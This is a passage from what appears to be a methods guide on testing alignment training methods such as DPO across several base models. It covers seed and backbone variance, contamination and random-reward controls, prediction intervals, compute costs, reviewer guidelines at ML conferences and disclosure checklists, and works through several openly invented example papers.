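SE = √( σ_B²/n_B + σ_P²/(n_B n_P) )

Here n_B is the number of base models, and n_P is the number of safety-training runs on each. The standard deviation is estimated at 2.7 points between base models (σ_B) and 2.1 points between safety-training runs (σ_P).

| Base models | Safety-training runs on each | Standard error, in points |
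|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.44 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.93 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.43 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.99 |

Two base models with one safety-training run each gave a more precise estimate than one base model with four runs. The confidence intervals of those two estimates overlap, but the formula explains the pattern, because extra seeds shrink only its second term. Even unlimited seeds on one base model would leave an error of 2.7 points.

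These numbers may overstate how much an alignment method's gain varies between backbones, because they describe the level of a score, and some of the variation cancels out when comparing two methods on the same backbone. But they may also understate it, because Chang's base models were as similar as separately trained models can be, and real backbones differ much more. As a rule of thumb, it is better to split eight runs of a method across four backbones with two seeds each than across two backbones with four seeds each. The second seed is still useful because without it the team cannot tell noise from a real difference between backbones.

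Testing more methods and backbones also creates more chances for a false positive. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) calculates the risk for four equally good models, which form six pairs. The chance of at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level is up to 26% if the tests are independent, and it was about 19% in the paper's simulations. A team can limit the problem by naming one main comparison in advance, such as the new method against tuned DPO, averaged over all the backbones. It can treat the other comparisons as exploratory or apply a stricter threshold to them.

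### Controls

Several cheap controls can show whether a gain comes from the method.

| Control | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| SFT on the same data | The gain comes from practice at the task |
| Random rewards, or preference pairs with the winner chosen by coin flip | The backbone improves without a useful training signal |
| Test problems newer than every backbone | Contamination |
| A second scoring program or judge on the same saved responses | The gain comes from format or style |
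| Tests of general ability | The method does damage elsewhere |

The team needs to run the controls on every base model it tests. Random rewards greatly raised scores on Qwen2.5-Math-7B but mostly didn't on Llama, so a team that ran this control only on Llama would wrongly conclude that its Qwen gains came from the real rewards. The useful number for each base model is the gain with real rewards minus the gain with random ones.

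Hochlehnert's team collected results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B that show why newer problems matter. Only the 2025 AIME contest took place after the model's release. The table gives average accuracy in percent for the base model and three versions that other groups trained with reinforcement learning.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 22.7 | 10.7 |
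| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 |
| LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 |

LIMR gained 10 points on the 2024 contest and lost about 1 on the 2025 contest. The order of the three methods also reversed, although their 2025 scores are close enough that this could be chance. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute the pattern to overfitting. The Fudan team found that this model could recite some of the 2024 problems, which suggests that contamination contributed.

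Another kind of training raised scores on both contests by similar amounts, so the 2025 problems don't seem to have been less sensitive to improvement, even though they were harder for this model. OpenThinker, made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on reasoning written by DeepSeek R1, gained 18.2 points on the 2024 contest and 18.7 on the 2025 one.

A test has to be newer than the newest backbone to be clean for every model. In mathematics, contest problems soon become too old, so computer-generated problems are a more lasting solution. For safety tests, a team can write new harmful requests after downloading the models and keep them private until it publishes.

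### A worked example

Suppose a team has done all this and measured the gain of its new method over tuned DPO. All the numbers here are invented.

| Backbone | Released | Starting score | Gain over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, family A, 8 billion parameters | April 2024 | 40 | +6.0 |
| Current, family A, 8 billion | February 2026 | 62 | +4.5 |
| Current, family B, 9 billion | March 2026 | 70 | +1.0 |
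| Current, family A, 30 billion | April 2026 | 78 | −0.5 |

The gain fell by 1.5 points between generations of family A, by 3.5 between families and by 5.0 between sizes. If each gain has a standard error of 1.5 points, the difference between two gains has a standard error of 2.1 points. The 1.5-point drop between generations could therefore easily be noise, but the 5.0-point drop between sizes probably is not.

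The mean of the four gains, ḡ, is 2.75 points, and their standard deviation, s, is 3.01. With n backbones, two different 95% intervals follow from these figures:

interval for the mean gain = ḡ ± t · s/√n

interval for the gain on one further backbone = ḡ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. It is 3.18 for four backbones and approaches 1.96 as the number of backbones grows. The first interval runs from about −2.0 to 7.5 points, and the second from about −8.0 to 13.5.

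The first formula gives a confidence interval for the average gain over the whole population of backbones, which matters to someone comparing methods in general. The second gives a prediction interval for the gain on a single new backbone, which matters to a developer about to train one model. In the second formula, the 1 under the square root accounts for differences between backbones, and the 1/n accounts for uncertainty about the mean.

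Testing more backbones reduces only the uncertainty about the mean. With 20 backbones and the same mean and standard deviation, the confidence interval would narrow to between 1.3 and 4.2 points, so the method would clearly help on average. The prediction interval would still run from −3.7 to 9.2, so a developer using the method on a new backbone could still get a worse model than with DPO.

A paper that reported only "an average gain of 2.75 points on four backbones" would hide all of this. The four separate gains fit in one row of a table, so there is no reason to leave them out.

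### Where the intervals fail

Both formulas assume that the backbones are independent random draws from the population the claim covers and that their gains are normally distributed. Real tests violate these assumptions in several ways.

If the claim covers only models released since late 2025, the older backbone is outside the population, and the team should leave out its gain of 6.0 points. The mean then falls to 1.7 points, and the prediction interval widens to between −11.1 and 14.4 because only three backbones remain.

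Four backbones are also too few to check whether the gains follow a normal distribution. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* discusses the same problem in medicine, where researchers combine trials that each have a different true effect. The usual formula there is

μ̂ ± t · √( τ̂² + SE(μ̂)² )

where μ̂ is the estimated mean effect, SE(μ̂) its standard error, and τ̂ the estimated spread of the true effects once measurement noise has been removed. Its t value has two fewer degrees of freedom than there are trials, a cautious adjustment without a firm theoretical basis. If measurement noise in the example were negligible, this version would give an interval from −11.7 to 17.2 instead of −8.0 to 13.5. When a small technical choice changes the answer this much, the data are thin.

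Even a correct 95% prediction interval guarantees less than most readers expect, because the 95% holds only on average over many repetitions of the whole study. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*. In their simulations with few trials, many intervals covered nearly all of the true effects but some covered far fewer than 95%, and a team can't tell which kind it has.

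Related backbones provide less information than independent ones. If a team tests two models from each of two families, and gains within a family have a correlation of 0.5, the four models provide about as much information on the average gain as 2.7 independent backbones. Closely related models can also give deceptively similar results. Gains of 3.2, 2.9, 2.6 and 2.3 have the same mean as the gains in the example but a narrower prediction interval, from 1.4 to 4.1. If all four models came from one developer, that interval would help predict the gain on the developer's next similar model, but it would be of little use for other developers' models.

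A simpler calculation doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it still assumes that the backbones are independent. If a method beats DPO on all four of four randomly chosen backbones, it could still lose on up to 53% of the population of backbones, at 95% confidence. To bring that limit below 10%, it would have to win on 29 out of 29.

### Looking for a trend

If gains shrink with each generation, the average of past gains is a poor forecast for the next model. A team can look for this pattern by plotting the gain against release date and, in a second plot, against starting score. In both plots, each point is one backbone with an error bar from repeated seeds, and different markers show family and size.

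The second plot can include a reference line for the case where the new method and DPO each close a fixed share of the headroom. The gap between them then shrinks in proportion to the headroom and reaches zero at a starting score of 100. In the example, a line through the oldest backbone's result predicts gains over DPO of 3.8, 3.0 and 2.2 points on the other three, while the actual gains were 4.5, 1.0 and −0.5. Less headroom could therefore explain the smaller gain on the newer 8-billion-parameter model, but could not by itself explain the loss to DPO on the largest one.

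In the plot against release date, each model gained less than the one before it, but the data are compatible with no decline. A fitted straight line falls by 2.4 points a year, with a 95% interval from a fall of 8.5 points a year to a rise of 3.7. Even if release date had no effect, four gains would line up from highest to lowest one time in 24.

The correlation between gain and starting score is stronger, at −0.93, but is also not statistically significant. With only four points, a correlation must exceed 0.95 in absolute value to pass the usual 5% threshold. The dates and starting scores are correlated at 0.94, so no analysis of these four backbones could separate their effects. The largest model is also the newest and has the highest starting score.

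A better test of whether a base model's age matters would compare an old and a new model of similar size within each of many families. If a method's gain typically fell by 3 points between generations, and the drop varied by 3 points across families, testing about ten families would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Most papers on a new method can't test that many, but several groups could do so together if they published their results for each base model in the same format.

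### What it costs

Li's study shows that broad comparisons can be affordable. It used about 235 GPU-hours, or about $700 at $3 an hour. Testing the models took about 60 of those hours. Model size affected the cost of a run most. DPO took 20 minutes on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and about six hours on the 7-billion-parameter one, even with LoRA. A hundred runs on the smaller model used 30 GPU-hours, while ten on the larger used 58.

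These times allow a rough estimate for the four-backbone design. A team that compares its method with DPO, tries six settings of each, and retrains the best setting of each with three new seeds would need 18 runs per backbone.

| Part of the test | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Three backbones of 7 to 9 billion parameters, at 6 hours a run | 324 |
| One backbone of about 30 billion, at 24 hours a run | 432 |
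| Scoring, at the same proportion as in Li's study | about 260 |
| Total | about 1,000 |

At the same hourly price, the test would cost about $3,000, or about $1,300 without the large model. Li trained on short mathematics problems, so training on long conversations would cost more. Generating new preference data or adding more rival methods would also increase the cost.

Shorter runs can make the design much cheaper. Chen and colleagues' runs took only about 30 minutes each on an H200 GPU. Doing 18 runs of that length on each of four small backbones would take 36 GPU-hours. That would cost a little over $100 at Li's price, although an H200 usually costs somewhat more to rent. Short runs only suit methods that work with little training.

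A team with a small budget can reduce the test to two backbones, the older one and a current model of similar size from a different family. On each backbone, it can try three settings each of the new method and DPO, retrain the best setting of each method with two new seeds, and add one run with random labels or rewards. That makes 11 runs per backbone, or 22 in total. These would take about 130 GPU-hours if each run takes six, or 11 GPU-hours if each takes half an hour, not counting scoring. If tuned DPO checkpoints already exist for the older backbone, the team can download them and skip five runs.

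Two backbones are too few for a useful prediction interval. Gains of 6.0 and 1.0 points, for example, would give an interval from about −52 to 59 points. A team with only two backbones should report both gains and limit its claim to the models it tested.

Changing both the model family and the generation makes the small version a harder test, but if the method fails, it is harder to tell why. The most useful next run is then on a current model from the same family as the older backbone. A gain there would suggest that the change of family caused the failure, while another failure would suggest that the newer generation did.

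## What reviewers can reasonably ask for

When a paper tests only older base models, a reviewer has to decide whether to ask for a newer one. ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for the main computational linguistics conferences, tells reviewers to count an omission like this as a fault only if the paper's argument depends on what was left out, since almost any paper would be more complete with some addition.

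A reviewer can apply this rule by imagining that the method shows no gain on the newer model. If the authors would then have to change their abstract, the abstract depends on the experiment and the request is fair. If everything in the paper would still be true, the reviewer can suggest the experiment, but its absence isn't a reason to reject the paper.

### The rules at ACL Rolling Review

Six of ACL Rolling Review's reviewer guidelines directly concern the choice of models. The table paraphrases them from the April 2026 version and shows how each applies to older base models. ACL Rolling Review often revises the guidelines and tells reviewers to check for a newer version before each assignment.

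| Code | Rule | For an older base model |
|---|---|---|
| H13 | A paper needs enough evidence for its own claims, and a reviewer who thinks another experiment is essential has to explain why | "Please add a newer model" needs a reason |
| H14 | Asking for a closed model is reasonable only if it bears directly on a claim | Being the best model available is not a reason |
| H15 | "I would have done it differently" is a valid criticism only if the authors' choice prevents an answer, the framing misleads, or the question is not worth asking | Preferring Qwen to Llama is not enough |
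| M4 | Authors should explain their choice of models and connect it to their claims | "Earlier papers used it" justifies a comparison with those papers, not a claim about current models |
| R2 | The sample should represent the population that the claim is about | Two models from 2023 and 2024 do not represent language models in general |
| G2 | Reviewers may object to a choice based on precedent if the precedent is unsound or outdated | Copying SimPO's set-up does not settle the question |

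H13 to H15 protect authors from unnecessary requests, while M4, R2 and G2 give reviewers grounds to object. The two groups rarely conflict, because which of them apply depends on what the paper claims. The guidelines illustrate R2 by noting that language models of a certain size are not the same as language models in general, and the same reasoning applies to models of a certain age.

The guidelines also protect authors who admit their limitations. A reviewer should not simply copy the limitations section into the list of weaknesses, and must explain why a limitation invalidates the work if they argue that it does. But if the abstract claims more than the experiments support, an admission near the end of the paper does not correct it, and the reviewer can ask the authors to change the abstract.

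Reviewers who want comparisons with recent methods should name the methods, and it makes sense to name the base model they want as well. If they ask only for "a newer model", a team could spend its budget on one that the reviewer considers too small or too similar to the old one.

### What authors can do during review

Authors have little time to run new experiments once the reviews arrive. ACL Rolling Review lets them report small additions that a reviewer asked for, such as another hyperparameter setting or one more baseline, but not results that require substantial new work. The least compute-intensive transfer test in the previous section needs 11 training runs on the new base model. That is probably too much for a response, but authors can narrow a claim immediately.

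A reviewer who thinks a newer model is essential should say so in the first review, because reviewers should not raise new problems after a revision unless the changes have produced contradictory or doubtful results. Sending a paper back is also a greater burden than it used to be. ACL Rolling Review (2026) received about 17,000 submissions in May 2026 and reports that submissions are growing far faster than its capacity to review them. Since October it has capped the number it accepts for review, and it guarantees a review only to papers whose authors provide a qualified reviewer.

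The machine-learning conference ICML (2026) tells reviewers to ask roughly three to five questions, mainly ones whose answers would probably change their evaluation, and to explain how the answers would change it. It also separates soundness from significance, so a reviewer can give a sound paper that claims a gain only on Mistral-7B a low score for significance if few people would benefit from knowing about that gain.

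NeurIPS's *Paper Checklist* (2026) tells authors to match their claims to how far they can expect the results to generalise. NeurIPS (2026) also has separate reviewing guidelines for some types of paper, including those on highly original ideas too broad to validate in a single paper and those reporting negative results. A method that worked on old models and failed on new ones could be a useful negative result.

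The robotics conference CoRL has the strictest rule. Its undated *Instruction for Rebuttal* page says that reviewers are told not to request additional experiments and that authors may ignore any such request. This rules out reasonable requests as well as unreasonable ones, so a reviewer who doubts that a result holds on newer models can only ask for a narrower claim or mark the paper down.

### Whether to insist on a current model

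The strongest reason to insist on newer base models is that readers will apply the method to current models, where it may help less or rank differently against other methods. Reviewers can also help break the habit of reusing the SimPO models, which saves each team from retuning rival methods. If reviewers stopped accepting these models as sufficient, a few teams would do the retuning and later teams could reuse their results.

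The most serious objection is that research groups have very unequal computing budgets. A reviewer can reduce the problem by asking for a current model of the same size as the old one. At the prices in Li's study, 11 runs of six hours each would cost about $200, not counting scoring. Groups that can't afford even that can still publish a narrower claim, provided reviewers don't treat the narrowing as a weakness.

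Researchers who study closed models pay the provider for access. Gringras and Salahshoor warn that without funding for this, independent groups may keep testing older models that are free to use. They want research funders to pay for access, but do not estimate how much difference this would make.

New models can also appear during review. Qwen3.5-9B came out on 2 March 2026, between ICML's submission deadline on 28 January and its review deadline on 12 March, so a reviewer could have asked for a model that did not exist when the paper was submitted. A cut-off date would prevent this. Under ACL Rolling Review's cut-off for related work, authors need to compare their work only with papers published at least three months before the original submission deadline. If ICML had applied the same rule to models, reviewers could have asked for Qwen3-8B, released in April 2025, but not Olmo-3-7B, released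 that November. Three months is an arbitrary limit, and perhaps too short for a team that has to retune several methods.

Providers can withdraw a hosted model before authors have run the extra experiments that reviewers request. They can also change it without changing its name, as *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* points out. Alignment papers mostly avoid these problems because teams download the weights they train, but many papers use a hosted model as the judge. If the provider retires the judge, scores from a new judge aren't comparable with the old ones. Reviewers can reasonably ask authors to save all their models' responses so that they can score them again with another judge.

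Well-studied open models have advantages, such as tuned results for rival methods and better-understood contamination, which are a good reason to keep the old model and add a current one. A team that has the resources for only one careful comparison can reasonably run it on Llama-3-8B if it limits its claim to that model.

These arguments support asking for results on one current model when a paper makes a claim about current models, but not requiring them in every paper. The reviewer should also consider whether a different model family would test the claim better than a newer release.

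If every team chose to narrow its claims, the literature would contain many sound papers about models that few people still train. Scoring significance separately helps, because reviewers can accept the narrower claim as correct and still favour papers that tested current models.

### A method said to beat DPO

Suppose a paper submitted in October 2026 introduces a new preference-training method and claims in its abstract that the method "consistently outperforms DPO". The paper reports tests on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where the method beat tuned DPO by 4 and 6 points on AlpacaEval 2. It explains the choice of models by saying that earlier papers used them.

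The claim covers many models that the authors did not test, and a failure on a current one would make the abstract wrong. A fair request could read:

> The abstract claims a general advantage over DPO, but both test models are more than two years old. Please compare the two methods on Qwen3.5-9B, trying the same number of settings for each, or limit the claim in the title and abstract to the two models tested. Either change would resolve this concern.

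The comparison would satisfy the reviewer's request whatever its result, because the request was for evidence about current models. If the gain on Qwen3.5-9B were 0.5 points with a standard error of 1.5, the authors could report clear gains on two older models and no clear gain on a newer one.

A gain of 4 points on Qwen3.5-9B would still not justify applying the word "consistently" to all models. With gains of 4, 6 and 4 points on the three models tested, the 95% prediction interval for the gain on another model would run from about −1 to 10 points. The authors could accurately write that the method beat DPO on all three.

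A comparison with untuned DPO would not be enough, nor would a new sentence in the limitations section if the abstract stayed the same.

### A mechanism in one model

Suppose researchers study how DPO makes Llama-3.1-8B write less toxic text. They find 200 neurons that become less active during training. When they restore the neurons' original activity, 70% of the toxic text returns. They name the model in the title and abstract and make no claim about other models.

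A newer model might work differently, but everything in this paper would still be true. A request for one is therefore only a suggestion. The age of Llama-3.1-8B may affect how interesting the result is, but not whether it is correct. The claim does depend on whether these particular neurons matter, so the reviewer could write:

> Could you restore 200 randomly chosen neurons from the same layers and report how much toxic text returns? If the effect is similar, the experiment does not show that the neurons you identified are special. Results from a second model would be interesting, but my score does not depend on them.

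If random neurons brought back only 5% of the toxic text, the result would support the claim about specific neurons. If they brought back 60%, the authors would have to withdraw that claim, although they could still report that DPO made the specific neurons less active.

Researchers who train a model only once have explained only one checkpoint. To claim that DPO generally works this way on Llama-3.1-8B, they need to repeat the training with a new seed and look for the same pattern. A reviewer can fairly ask for this second run or for a narrower claim.

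If the same experiments appeared in a paper titled "How DPO reduces toxicity", the reviewer could ask the authors to add the model's name to the title or test the explanation on other models.

### A safety fix for deployed systems

In the last example, a new fine-tuning method makes Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 refuse 90% of harmful requests, up from 45%. The abstract recommends the method as "a practical fix for deployed chat systems". Companies usually give such systems much more safety training than this model received, and also need them to answer harmless questions. The experiment did not test whether the method improves a model with that much safety training or whether it makes the model refuse harmless questions, and the recommendation depends on both.

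> The abstract recommends this method for deployed systems. Please test it on a current open model that has had its developer's full safety training. Please report how often the model refuses harmful and harmless requests, and one measure of its general ability, before and after applying your method. Otherwise, please remove the recommendation and limit the claim to the model tested.

The current model may have little room to improve. Suppose it already refuses 97% of 500 harmful requests and the method halves its failures, from 3% to 1.5%. If the two scores are independent, the 1.5-point gain has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so it could be noise. The test would need about 780 requests for the gain to be twice its standard error. A reviewer should accept either a larger test or a harder one on which the model fails more often.

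If the method has no effect on the current model, the authors may want to present it as a repair for models whose specialist training has weakened their refusals. To support that narrower claim, they would have to test the method on such models, as Chawla and colleagues did with AlignBeam.

Reviewers would usually be unfair to ask for tests on a leading closed model, because outsiders can't train one. The request could be fair if the fix were a prompt or an output filter, which researchers could test through the provider's normal service. Such a test would bear directly on the claim, which is about deployed systems, as H14 requires.

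Reviewers have good reason to be strict with claims like this one, because a company that believed the abstract might rely on the method and leave out another safeguard. By contrast, if a new preference method turns out to be slightly worse than DPO, the result is usually just a somewhat worse model.

### What papers should disclose

Reviewers can make these judgements more easily if authors state which models they used and which ones their conclusions cover. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI for this purpose. They designed it for studies that test a finished model on an applied task, so method papers would need an adapted version. The right-hand column of the table lists possible adaptations.

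| VERSIO-AI item | Use in a paper on an alignment method |
|---|---|
| 1. Exact model version | Essential, including the checkpoint's revision and stage of training |
| 2. Provider and access method | Mainly for hosted judges |
| 3. Dates of access or testing | Mainly for hosted judges, but also shows which newer models were available |
| 4. Model tier and reason for choosing it | Essential, with a reason for each backbone |
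| 5. Capability frame | Essential, as a statement of which models the claim covers |
| 6. Comparator and its version | Essential, including how the authors tuned each rival method |
| 7–8. Reasoning mode and effort | Only if a backbone or judge has a reasoning mode |
| 9–10. Tools and agent software | Only if the model uses them |
| 11. Prompting strategy | Essential, including the chat template before and after training |
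| 12. Sampling settings and number of runs | Essential, with training seeds listed separately |
| 13. Match between conclusions and evidence | Essential |

The capability frame in item 5 specifies whether a conclusion is about frontier models, deployed models or one product tier. In an example from Gringras and Salahshoor, a paper tests the small model gpt-5.4-mini. The paper would fail this item if it presented its results as evidence about the frontier, but pass if it presented them as evidence about deployed models. Similarly, a method paper based on Qwen2.5-7B could pass with a claim about small open models from 2024, but not with one about current models.

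Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject papers without review if they fail item 1, 5 or 7. They estimate that reporting all three would take about two sentences. But the checklist's separate specification uses items 1 and 3 instead, so a paper without a test date could pass one version and fail the other. Neither version suits method papers well, because item 7 often doesn't apply to them and the test date matters less when researchers store the weights themselves.

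Method papers also need to report some things that VERSIO-AI does not list as separate items. These include each backbone's starting score, the source of the training responses and the number of settings the authors tried for each method.

A proposal from July 2026 focuses on how conclusions age. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* uses "claim currency" for how well the evidence still supports a conclusion after models and the systems around them have changed. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* divides claims into four types:

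- Claims about current capabilities or rankings can become outdated after one major release.
- Claims about deployed systems, such as how often they refuse requests, can change with the model or the product around it.
- Claims about mechanisms and patterns of error vary, because a pattern can persist even when scores change.
- Claims about people and institutions often last longer.

The three invented papers fall into the first three types, and the requests they received differ accordingly. The claim about DPO is a ranking, and the safety claim is about deployed systems. The study of neurons is about a mechanism, and it needs a newer model only if it claims that the mechanism also occurs in newer models.

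Reviewers can reasonably ask authors to state which type of claim they are making, describe the exact system they tested, and date their conclusions. Once the paper is accepted, authors can add a note on relevant models released since the experiments. For important claims that are likely to change, reviewers can ask authors to choose a small set of test cases in advance and run them on a successor model. Authors would publish these results as a dated addition, leave the original analysis unchanged, and name an event or date that would prompt another check.

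The small follow-up test needs adapting for method papers, because running fewer test cases saves little when training accounts for most of the cost, as it did in Li's study. A team could train one new base model twice, once with its own method and once with DPO, using the published settings for both. A clear gain over DPO would be encouraging, but failure to find one would be harder to interpret.

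For the invented DPO paper, a short statement could read:

> We trained and tested all models between June and September 2026. Our claim covers Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Qwen3.5-9B was available, but we did not test it. We plan to compare our method with DPO on one newer model by June 2027.

A reviewer could check this against the abstract in a minute. For most method papers, such a statement and the essential items in the table would be enough.

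### Whether checklists change practice

There is no evidence yet that either proposal changes what researchers do. Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in the second quarter of 2028, but acknowledge that attributing any change to the checklist would need a separate study. For the claim-currency proposal, nobody has shown that different reviewers would classify the same claim the same way, or that a small follow-up test predicts the result of a full one.

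Authors may not take checklists seriously unless they are enforced. ACL Rolling Review requires a checklist on responsible research, and some authors answered "yes" to every question, including those that did not apply to their work. Since December 2024, serious violations can lead to rejection without review. A written statement of which models a claim covers is harder to complete without thinking than a checkbox, and reviewers can compare it with the abstract.

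Better reporting in 2028 would not by itself show that VERSIO-AI had worked. In the full texts that Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse, the share of papers reporting every applicable setting had already risen from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026.
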